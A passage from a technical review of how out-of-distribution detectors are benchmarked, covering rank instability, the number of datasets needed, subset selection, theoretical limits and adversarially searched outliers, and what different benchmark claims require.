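Changing the measure has a similar effect. With FPR95, the AUGRC winner stayed in the leading group in 83% of the 48 cases, but the groups averaged 4.1 detectors instead of 2.5. A measure taken at one threshold separates detectors less well than one that covers all thresholds.

### Rank instability in anomaly detection

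In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) directly studied how rankings vary with the number of datasets. They looked at a related task, finding unusual rows in tables, which uses no image classifier. They ran seven algorithms on 690 datasets and repeatedly changed one part of the benchmark at a time: the datasets, the measure, the algorithms' settings or the random seeds.

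They define rank instability as the standard deviation of an algorithm's rank across benchmark settings, averaged over the algorithms:

$$\sigma_{\text{rank}} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{algorithm}}\Big(\operatorname{std}_{\text{setting}}\big(\text{Rank}(\text{algorithm}, \text{setting})\big)\Big)$$

The instability was about 0.34 of a rank, while the seven algorithms' average ranks ranged only from 3.37 to 4.88. If those averages were evenly spaced, neighbours would be 0.25 apart. With independent errors of 0.34 each, two neighbours would appear in the wrong order about 30% of the time.

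Klüttermann and colleagues tried suites of 25, 100 and 400 datasets, and larger suites gave more stable rankings. The choice of datasets and the algorithms' settings caused most of the instability. The choice between two common measures had a smaller but noticeable effect, and random seeds had almost none.

Five of the seven algorithms came first in more than 10% of benchmark settings, and every competitive algorithm came first at least once within eight randomly chosen settings. But one weak algorithm won only one of 1,016 settings, and another never won.

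Instability fell to about 0.2 with roughly 200 datasets, which would reduce the error rate for evenly spaced neighbours to about 19%. After that, adding datasets helped little. If the instability has a part that depends on the datasets and a part that doesn't, then

$$\sigma_{\text{rank}}^2 \approx \frac{v}{n} + r$$

where $n$ is the number of datasets, $v$ reflects how much they differ, and $r$ comes from settings, measures and seeds. More datasets reduce only the first term. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 datasets, and testing each algorithm with several settings.

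The figure of 200 refers to separate datasets, not dataset pairs. Each one contains its own normal and unusual rows, so by design no two tests share a dataset. Fifteen image datasets give 210 ordered pairs but only 15 trained models, so these pairs provide much less independent evidence than 210 separate datasets would.

Their result on random seeds may not carry over either, because they chose lightweight algorithms. Most OOD detectors depend on a trained network, and Szyc and colleagues found that the seed can matter a great deal in that setting.

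### Choosing a few datasets that keep the ranking

If large collections are expensive, a well-chosen part might give the same ranking. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* tested this in three fields, none of them OOD detection. It describes each dataset by a list of numbers, such as its size or typical patterns, and uses these descriptions to choose a subset before running any of the models under comparison. One method, farthest-first selection, works like this:

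1. Start with the dataset furthest from the average description.
2. For every other dataset, find the distance to the nearest one already chosen.
3. Add the dataset for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subset is large enough.

An alternative is to group the datasets into clusters and use the most typical dataset from each. The study then compares how the subset and the full collection rank models, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For time series classification, the best selection method reached a correlation of 0.95 with five of 112 datasets.

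The table shows the median number of datasets needed to reach a correlation of 0.90, taken over the selection methods and dataset descriptions that reached it. The cautious figure uses the unfavourable end of the 95% interval instead of the average.

| Field | Full collection | Models | Needed on average | Needed, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 112 datasets | 35 | 5 | 11 |
| Language tasks | 57 tasks | 31 | 5.5 | 12 |
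| Recommender systems | 30 datasets | 9 | 15 | Not reached with 20 |

For recommender systems, no selection method had a better rank correlation than choosing at random. The study attributes this to the dataset descriptions, citing results from an artificial benchmark. When the descriptions reflected what made models succeed or fail, farthest-first selection reduced the average error in a model's mean rank from 2.1 places to 1.1. When they were mostly noise, the error fell only from 2.2 to 2.1.

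A subset's ranking of the 21 detectors can correlate highly with the full ranking and still put the wrong detector first, which would mislead someone looking for the best one. On the language tasks, farthest-first selection preserved the overall order better than random choice. But on mean reciprocal rank, a measure that depends on getting the top place right, farthest-first selection averaged about 0.44 (with cosine distance), compared with 0.64 for random choice and 0.69 for the cluster method.

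This method might shorten an enumerated collection of pairs, but to save much training it would need to select datasets rather than individual pairs. Choosing five of 20 datasets gives 20 ordered pairs and requires training five models, while 20 pairs picked individually could require up to 20 models.

It would also need descriptions that predict how detectors behave, and descriptions of pairs have to reflect which dataset is ID and which supplies the outliers. Only some of the distances that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used to sort outliers do this. The Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two datasets' image features, is 0.159 for both CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10, so it can't distinguish the two tests. The distance from the outliers to the nearest ID class does change, from 0.81 to 0.73.

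Farthest-first selection also favours unusual datasets. If a collection of photographs also included constant images and noise, the method would probably choose those early, although they provide little information about how detectors rank on photographs. A subset that reproduces the full collection's ranking also reproduces the effects of any fault in that collection, such as contamination.

The method therefore looks promising for getting a quick estimate before a full evaluation. To use it for a final ranking, researchers would first need to run many detectors on a full collection of pairs and check that the subset gives the same winner, including when they test new kinds of detector that weren't used to choose the subset.

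### The gap and the spread

No fixed number of pairs or datasets is enough in general. The number needed depends on how far apart the detectors are and how much the gap varies between datasets. Suppose one detector's true average lead is $\delta$, and its lead varies between independent datasets with standard deviation $\sigma$. To have an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero, we need about

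$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

datasets. This gives:

| Spread of the lead | Lead of 0.10 | Lead of 0.03 | Lead of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 22 | 196 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 87 | 784 |
| 0.20 | 31 | 348 | 3,136 |

The formula underestimates how many datasets are needed when that number is small, because a few datasets can't give a reliable estimate of the spread. It still shows that a lead half as large needs about four times as many datasets. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* derives a bound that uses the same ratio. Under its assumptions, the chance of putting two models in the wrong order on a dataset is at most $\exp(-g^2/4s^2)$, where $g$ is the estimated gap between them and $s$ is the remaining uncertainty about each model. The bound is 37% when the gap is twice the uncertainty and 2% when it is four times the uncertainty.

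The number of datasets needed to compare two detectors depends on how much the difference between their AUROCs varies across datasets, not on how much each AUROC varies. If both detectors have high AUROCs on SVHN and low ones on CIFAR-100, their scores vary a lot, but the difference between them may hardly change. Comparing two similar detectors can therefore take fewer datasets than you would expect from the spread in their AUROCs.

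For the gradient detector and the typicality test with Glow, the average lead was 0.126, and the averages for the five ID datasets had a standard deviation of 0.128. With these values, the formula requires about eight ID datasets, which a small laboratory could manage. If a new detector beats the previous best by 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the formula requires almost 800.

Even on a large collection of datasets, some methods may not differ significantly. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 27 methods for tabular data on 142 datasets. It used the Friedman test and then the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size and checks whether the larger differences mostly favor one method. After Holm's correction, 91 of the 351 pairs of methods showed no significant difference.

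*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) warns that results usually vary so much between datasets that a study with too few will be underpowered (likely to miss real differences). Researchers can estimate the spread from a first batch of datasets and then calculate how many more they need. If they can't collect that many, they should report the two detectors as tied.

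## What makes a benchmark adequate

A large suite can show convincingly that one detector leads on that suite. Most readers want to conclude more, namely that the leading detector is the best one to use. The full inference runs as follows:

1. Every pair tests the same ability, which is recognising inputs from outside the training distribution.
2. The pairs represent the outliers that matter.
3. The summary puts the detectors in the right order.
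4. So the detector at the top is the best one.

Adding datasets makes the ranking of detectors more reliable, as the formulas for the number of datasets show. But it can't make the dataset pairs test the same ability, and it makes them representative only if the new datasets resemble the outliers that users will meet.

### Whether every pair tests the same ability

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues argue that common detectors don't measure whether an input comes from the training distribution. MSP measures a classifier's uncertainty about which known class to choose, and the Mahalanobis detector measures how unusual an input's features are. Both measures can mislead. For example, an ImageNet photograph that shows several known objects makes the classifier uncertain, although it is in-distribution. When the researchers used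 only such photographs as in-distribution data, with ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, uncertainty-based detectors had AUROCs of only about 0.6.

A detector that relies on a network's features can fail because the network learns only what its task requires. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly, but the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537 when dogs were the outliers. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

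Their main experiment measured how much of the Mahalanobis detector's error has this cause. It used four ImageNet-1K classifiers (two ResNets and two ViTs) and three outlier sets (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist):

1. Train a linear classifier, with the correct labels, to separate the features of ID images from those of the outliers. Its AUROC on held-out images, $A_{\text{oracle}}$, indicates how much the features could reveal.
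2. Find the directions in which the features of ID images and outliers together vary most. Keep the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number gives the Mahalanobis detector its best AUROC, $A_{\text{select}}$.
3. Run the ordinary Mahalanobis detector on all the features to get $A_{\text{Maha}}$.

The detector's shortfall from a perfect AUROC then splits into three parts:

$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{select}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{select}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

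Selecting the directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But selecting them requires the outliers, and the best directions for one outlier set don't suit another. On the smaller ViT, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set and made it worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A dataset pair therefore partly tests whether a detector's fixed weighting of features happens to suit that pair's outliers.

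Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 settings with no leaked classes. A classifier trained with labels separated the outliers with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only on in-distribution data matched it.

Two of Li and colleagues' arguments are weaker than they look. They use a linear classifier as a stand-in for the best possible detector, but one with a curved boundary might do better, so the missing information they call an irreducible error may not be irreducible. They also report that MSP and similar detectors do no better than chance on the striped images in Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this class often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so detectors are right to accept some of those images.

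A score that measures the wrong thing can still be useful, so Li and colleagues' results do not require their conclusion that using ordinary classifiers for detection is fundamentally flawed. Across 14 networks and three outlier sets, maximum softmax probability (MSP) accepted an average of 66.5% of outliers at the usual threshold. On ImageNet-OOD, though, the share accepted fell from 83.2% with a ResNet-18 to 56.2% with a very large ViT, so better features help even when the scoring method stays the same.

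Users may also want something other than OOD detection. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should catch the classifier's errors, wherever the inputs come from. They tested six monitors: MSP, Energy, each of these combined with ReAct, the Mahalanobis detector, and Outside-the-Box, which flags features that fall outside the range seen in training. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN served as ID datasets, each with nine outlier sets:

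- three datasets with new classes
- three altered versions of the ID images (brightened, blurred and pixelated)
- three sets of adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool the network

That makes 27 OOD datasets, and two network designs double the number of tests to 54.

Before comparing the monitors, they simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels. Even on the outliers with new classes, its median share of errors caught was below 93%, because it accepts every ID image that the classifier gets wrong. If a share $q$ of all inputs has new classes, and the classifier misclassifies a share $e$ of the rest, a perfect OOD detector catches this share of the errors:

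$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,e}$$

With $e = 7.5\%$, this is 93% when there are as many outliers as ID images, but 12% when only 1% of inputs are outliers. A benchmark with equal numbers of outliers and ID images can therefore make a detector look much more useful than it will be where outliers are rare.

A perfect OOD detector rejects every altered image, including those the classifier still labels correctly. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 images, their network still classified 80.4% of them correctly, compared with 93.7% of the originals. Rejecting every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each error.

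Comparing every pair of monitors with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave different rankings for finding outliers and for finding errors. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead on outliers. ReAct's benefit was also easier to see on errors.

The results for MSP in *One Model, Many Behaviors* suggest how a detector can perform differently at OOD detection and at catching classification errors. MSP tends to give misclassified ID images scores typical of OOD images, which hurts it in the first task but helps it in the second.

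Two thirds of the tests by Guérin and colleagues used altered or adversarial images, which the classifier can still label correctly. The two rankings may be closer in tests that use only new classes. Still, *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection were generally worse at detecting errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) calls a joint test on ID errors and outliers more realistic but under-explored.

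The term "out-of-distribution" causes some confusion because researchers use it for different kinds of data. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They warn that progress on one kind can look like progress on all of them. Averaging a detector's scores over several kinds ranks it for a particular mixture, and changing the mixture can change the ranking.

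### Whether the pairs represent the outliers that matter

A detector reduces each input to a single number, which discards most of the information in it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that every such score has outlier distributions on which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector knows the ID distribution exactly, as long as different inputs can share a score. The construction is short:

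1. Draw an input from the ID distribution and compute its score.
2. Replace it with an input that has the same score, always choosing from a small part of the inputs that share it.
3. The replacements follow a new distribution, but their scores follow the old one.
4. Any threshold flags the same share of replacements as of ID inputs, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Their example uses points in the plane that follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The log-density depends only on the distance $r$ from the centre:

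$$\log p(x_1,x_2) = -\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}r^2, \qquad r^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2$$

We make the outliers by moving each point to $(z,z)$, where $z = \sqrt{(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2}$. For example, (0.6, 0.8) moves to about (0.71, 0.71), and both points are at distance 1 from the origin. The outliers all lie on one diagonal line, which is easy to see in a plot, but their densities match those of the ID points. The likelihood detector and the typicality test both depend only on the density, so each has an AUROC of 0.5.

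A different score, the gap $|x_1 - x_2|$, is zero for these outliers because they lie on the diagonal. It is almost never zero for ID points, so a detector that flags small gaps is perfect on this set. But if we make outliers by adding 10 to both coordinates of every ID point, the gaps don't change and this detector can't distinguish the outliers from ID points. A density score can, because their densities are tiny.

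| Outliers | Likelihood detector | Gap detector |
|---|---|---|
| Points moved to the diagonal | 0.5 | 1 |
| Points shifted by 10 in both coordinates | Almost 1 | 0.5 |

We can make either detector outperform the other by including more outlier sets of the kind it handles well. Adding sets shows which detector is better only if we know which kinds of outliers will occur, and how often.

One could object that the points on the diagonal are not real outliers, since each could have come from the ID distribution. Zhang and colleagues themselves think it reasonable to assume that real pairs such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap, because one wouldn't expect to find a house number among CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles. If the pairs don't overlap, a perfect likelihood model would give every outlier a density of zero and detect them all.

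Real models aren't perfect, and a small error is enough to spoil detection. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and 10,000 possible outliers. If a model wrongly gives the outliers a total probability of 1%, spread evenly, each outlier gets $0.01/10{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, while each ID image gets $0.99/1{,}000{,}000 = 0.99 \times 10^{-6}$. Every outlier then has a higher probability than every ID image, even though 99% of the images the model generates are ID. With only 100 possible outliers, an error of 0.01% would have the same effect.

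Later theory confirms that detection needs assumptions about the outliers. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves several impossibility theorems and derives conditions that any learnable case must meet. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning can fail even when ID data and outliers never overlap, but also gives algorithms for the cases where learning is possible.

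These proofs leave open whether ordinary images expose the blind spots. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, looked for them directly. Starting from a known outlier set, they searched for similar images that a detector finds familiar. They used three kinds of variation: moving, turning, stretching or slanting an image; changing its colours; and generating a new one with a network trained on the outlier set. The search works like this:

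1. Describe each variation by a few numbers, such as an angle and a scale. Moving takes five numbers, recolouring four and generating 64.
2. Change the numbers slightly at random and score the resulting image.
3. Keep the change if the image looks more familiar to the detector. If it looks less familiar, keep the change only sometimes, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
4. After 2,000 steps, take the most familiar-looking image found.
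5. Do this 5,000 times, and compute the AUROC for the resulting images against ordinary ID images.

The table shows six detectors with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. All six have AUROCs above 0.99 on the original SVHN images.

| Detector | SVHN, original | SVHN, moved | SVHN, recoloured | SVHN, generated | CelebA, original | CelebA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.484 |
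| ROWL | 0.997 | 0.675 | 0.969 | 0.659 | 0.991 | 0.559 |
| OE | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 | 0.992 | 0.736 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 | 0.998 | 0.771 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 | 0.882 | 0.145 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 | 0.796 | 0.046 |

CSI combines several scores from features learned without class labels. OE (outlier exposure) trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a separate collection of outliers. ATOM and ROWL train with both outliers and adversarial images. SNGP trains the network to preserve distances between inputs.

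On the original SVHN images, the six detectors' scores are within 0.005 of each other. On generated house numbers, they range from 0.169 to 0.893. CSI is clearly the best there, but on generated faces its score falls to 0.484 and ATOM leads. Yoon and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

Detectors also differ in which outliers they miss. The Mahalanobis detector accepts pink and cyan images as in-distribution with high confidence, while SSD accepts pictures of blond women. Detectors of similar design often miss the same images, but OE and CSI each detect the images the other misses. A fixed outlier set will, by chance, contain more of one detector's failure cases than another's.

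These AUROCs describe the worst variation the search found, so they don't estimate how often a detector would miss a randomly turned or recoloured house number. The test also favours detectors trained on similar variations. Yoon and colleagues suggest this is why CSI did well on moved and recoloured images.

### Claims about a stated family of outliers

A benchmark can be useful without covering every conceivable outlier, because it can support a limited claim, for example that detector A separates collections of small colour photographs better than detector B when the collections share no classes. Zhang and colleagues accept this, writing that comparing scores is useful once researchers have specified and standardised the family of outliers. The objection by Li and colleagues is also much weaker against a claim that is only about which inputs a detector flags, since such a claim can be true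 whatever the score measures.

When a benchmark enumerates dataset pairs by a stated rule, readers can see which datasets were eligible and which pairs the researchers excluded. They can then judge whether their own case belongs to the family of pairs the benchmark covers, which they would have to guess with a hand-picked suite. Farquhar and Gal's template for describing the kind of shift a study covers could accompany the rule.

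A family of dataset pairs can be explicitly defined and still be irrelevant to a given application. A rule such as "all ordered pairs of these 20 datasets" can draw only on existing datasets, and those are mostly web photographs. The average over such a family may be a poor guide to how well a detector will work in a factory or a hospital, however many pairs it includes.

This is why Tajwar and colleagues recommend studying narrower problems, in which detectors might behave consistently. They mention two existing proposals, one that withholds a class from training and uses it as the outliers and one that looks for corrupted images of known classes. Narrowing the problem doesn't guarantee consistency, though. They report that the study of corrupted images still found inconsistent rankings of methods. They also narrowed the problem themselves by letting detectors tune on outliers, but ODIN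 and the Mahalanobis detector still swapped ranks when training data were scarce.

Researchers can combine narrowing with enumeration by defining a narrow family, such as foreign objects photographed by one type of sorting machine, and then enumerating the datasets within it. A broad collection can also help them find narrow families, if its results are available for each pair. Tajwar and colleagues also ask for more research on how a dataset's statistics relate to a detector's performance, which requires many varied pairs.

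### Three claims and what they require

What a benchmark needs depends on what its authors want to conclude. The table sets out the requirements for three common claims.

| | General ranking | Fitness for one application | Diagnosis of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Both, wherever labels allow | Only the one in use | Both, to compare causes |
| Dataset checks | A sample from every dataset | Every test image | Every image behind a failure |
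| Synthetic inputs | Reported apart from the average | Those the equipment can produce | As many kinds as possible |
| Held-out outliers | Whole datasets | Whole sources, one at a time | New cases that confirm the failure |
| Repeated training | On some of the ID datasets | Only if the model will be retrained | For every failure |
| Reported spread | Interval over datasets | Error rate for each source | Result for each case and run |
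| Models trained | 100 or more | None to about ten | One to about 20 |

### A general ranking

Ranking one detector above another in general means predicting that it would also do better on new datasets of the same kind. The datasets are therefore the sample, and the uncertainty interval has to reflect how much results vary from one dataset to another.

Suppose a detector's lead varies between ID datasets with a standard deviation of 0.10, and between training runs on the same dataset with a standard deviation of 0.05. With $n$ independent datasets and $s$ runs on each, the average lead has variance

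$$\frac{0.10^2}{n} + \frac{0.05^2}{ns}$$

Training costs $ns$ runs. For a given number of runs, the second term is fixed, so only more datasets can reduce the variance. To detect a true lead of 0.03 with the same 80% chance as before, the requirements are:

| Runs per dataset | ID datasets needed | Models trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 109 |
| 3 | 94 | 282 |
| 9 | 90 | 810 |

One run on each of many datasets is the most efficient use of computing power. Klüttermann and colleagues likewise recommend more varied datasets over more random seeds for anomaly detection when computing power is limited. Some repeats are still necessary to measure the noise from training, and repeating ten of the 109 datasets twice more would add 20 runs. Researchers should also vary the network design and training recipe across the datasets, because otherwise the ranking might hold for only one design and recipe.

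No study described so far is this large. De la Jara and colleagues used 18 ID datasets, enough to reliably detect a lead of about 0.07 under the same assumptions. They avoided training by using frozen vision-language models, but their ranking applies only to detectors on such models. Lee and Kang also trained no classifiers for their ImageNet results, but their CIFAR-100 results required 18 training runs. At that rate, 109 ID datasets would require 1,962 runs.

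The dataset checks should look for duplicates as well as contamination. De la Jara and colleagues confirmed that one photograph appears in both Places and ImageNet, so a detector would be wrong to flag it as an outlier.

A benchmark must keep its test datasets out of detector tuning, as OD-test does. Lee and Kang point to a rule from domain generalization, the study of models that must work on new kinds of data, that results should carry a disclaimer if the settings were chosen on the test data. OOD detection has not yet adopted this rule.

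### Fitness for one application

Someone choosing a detector for a food-sorting machine already has a trained network and knows which data are in-distribution. If the network was trained on nuts and the outliers are stones, results for a network trained on stones, with nuts as the outliers, are irrelevant. If the network will stay as it is, detectors can be evaluated on it without further training. If the operator plans to retrain it regularly, the results should cover several retrained versions, since some detectors' performance varies a lot between training runs.

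The operator needs error rates at the threshold in use, because a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an outlier, and the detector catches 90% of outliers and wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs. Out of a million inputs, it flags 900 outliers and 49,950 ID inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. The test should also count the classifier's mistakes on ID inputs, for the reasons Guérin and colleagues give.

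For a known source of outliers, the number of images determines how precise the result is. If the detector catches all 300 randomly chosen stones, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of stones from that source, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

Unknown sources are much harder to cover, because the sample size is then the number of sources, however many images each one has. Suppose the operator holds out ten sources in turn, and the detector passes on all ten. The operator can then say with 95% confidence only that the detector would fail on fewer than 26% of similar sources, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. Lowering that limit to 5% would take passes on 59 sources. Both limits hold only if the tested sources are a fair sample of those that will turn up.

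The operator could instead train a detector on labelled outliers. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), such detectors tend to outperform those trained without labelled outliers, but they need complete and accurately labelled data. Li and colleagues demonstrated the risk of incomplete data by training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

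The relevant synthetic inputs are ones that imitate faults the equipment can produce, such as a black frame from a dead camera. Real recordings of these faults are even better.

### A diagnosis of failures

A single clear case is enough to show that a detector can fail, even if the case isn't typical. Constant images, noise and searches like the one by Yoon and colleagues are therefore more useful for this purpose than for ranking detectors. The hard part is establishing that the detector is at fault, and why.

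Faulty data are the first explanation to rule out when a detector scores poorly. Balachandran's detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos because they were labelled as OOD even though the network had been trained on them. Replacing the memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen, raised the AUROC to 0.936 and pointed to this cause without any retraining. To confirm it, Balachandran deleted each of four classes in turn and retrained the document classifier five times for each, for a total of 20 models, then trained 15 more for a similar test on text.

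The general method is to change one thing at a time. Swapping which dataset in a pair is in-distribution and which is the outlier set can show whether a likelihood detector fails because the outliers are simpler than the in-distribution data. Retraining with new seeds shows whether the failure is due to the detector or occurs only with one trained network. Comparing two training sets with five seeds each takes ten models.

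A search for failures requires no new classifiers, but it can still take a lot of computation. Yoon and colleagues' design uses 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps for each kind of variation, which means scoring ten million images. At the speeds they report for one graphics card, this takes about half an hour with OE and about three days with CSI. Creating new images during the search also requires a trained image generator for each outlier set.

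Anyone who fixes a detector's failure should also test the detector on other kinds of variation. Three of the detectors in that study, GOOD, ACET and CEDA, were specially trained to withstand tiny changes to the pixels. Their AUROCs were between 0.943 and 0.987 on the original house numbers but fell to between 0.565 and 0.753 on moved ones.
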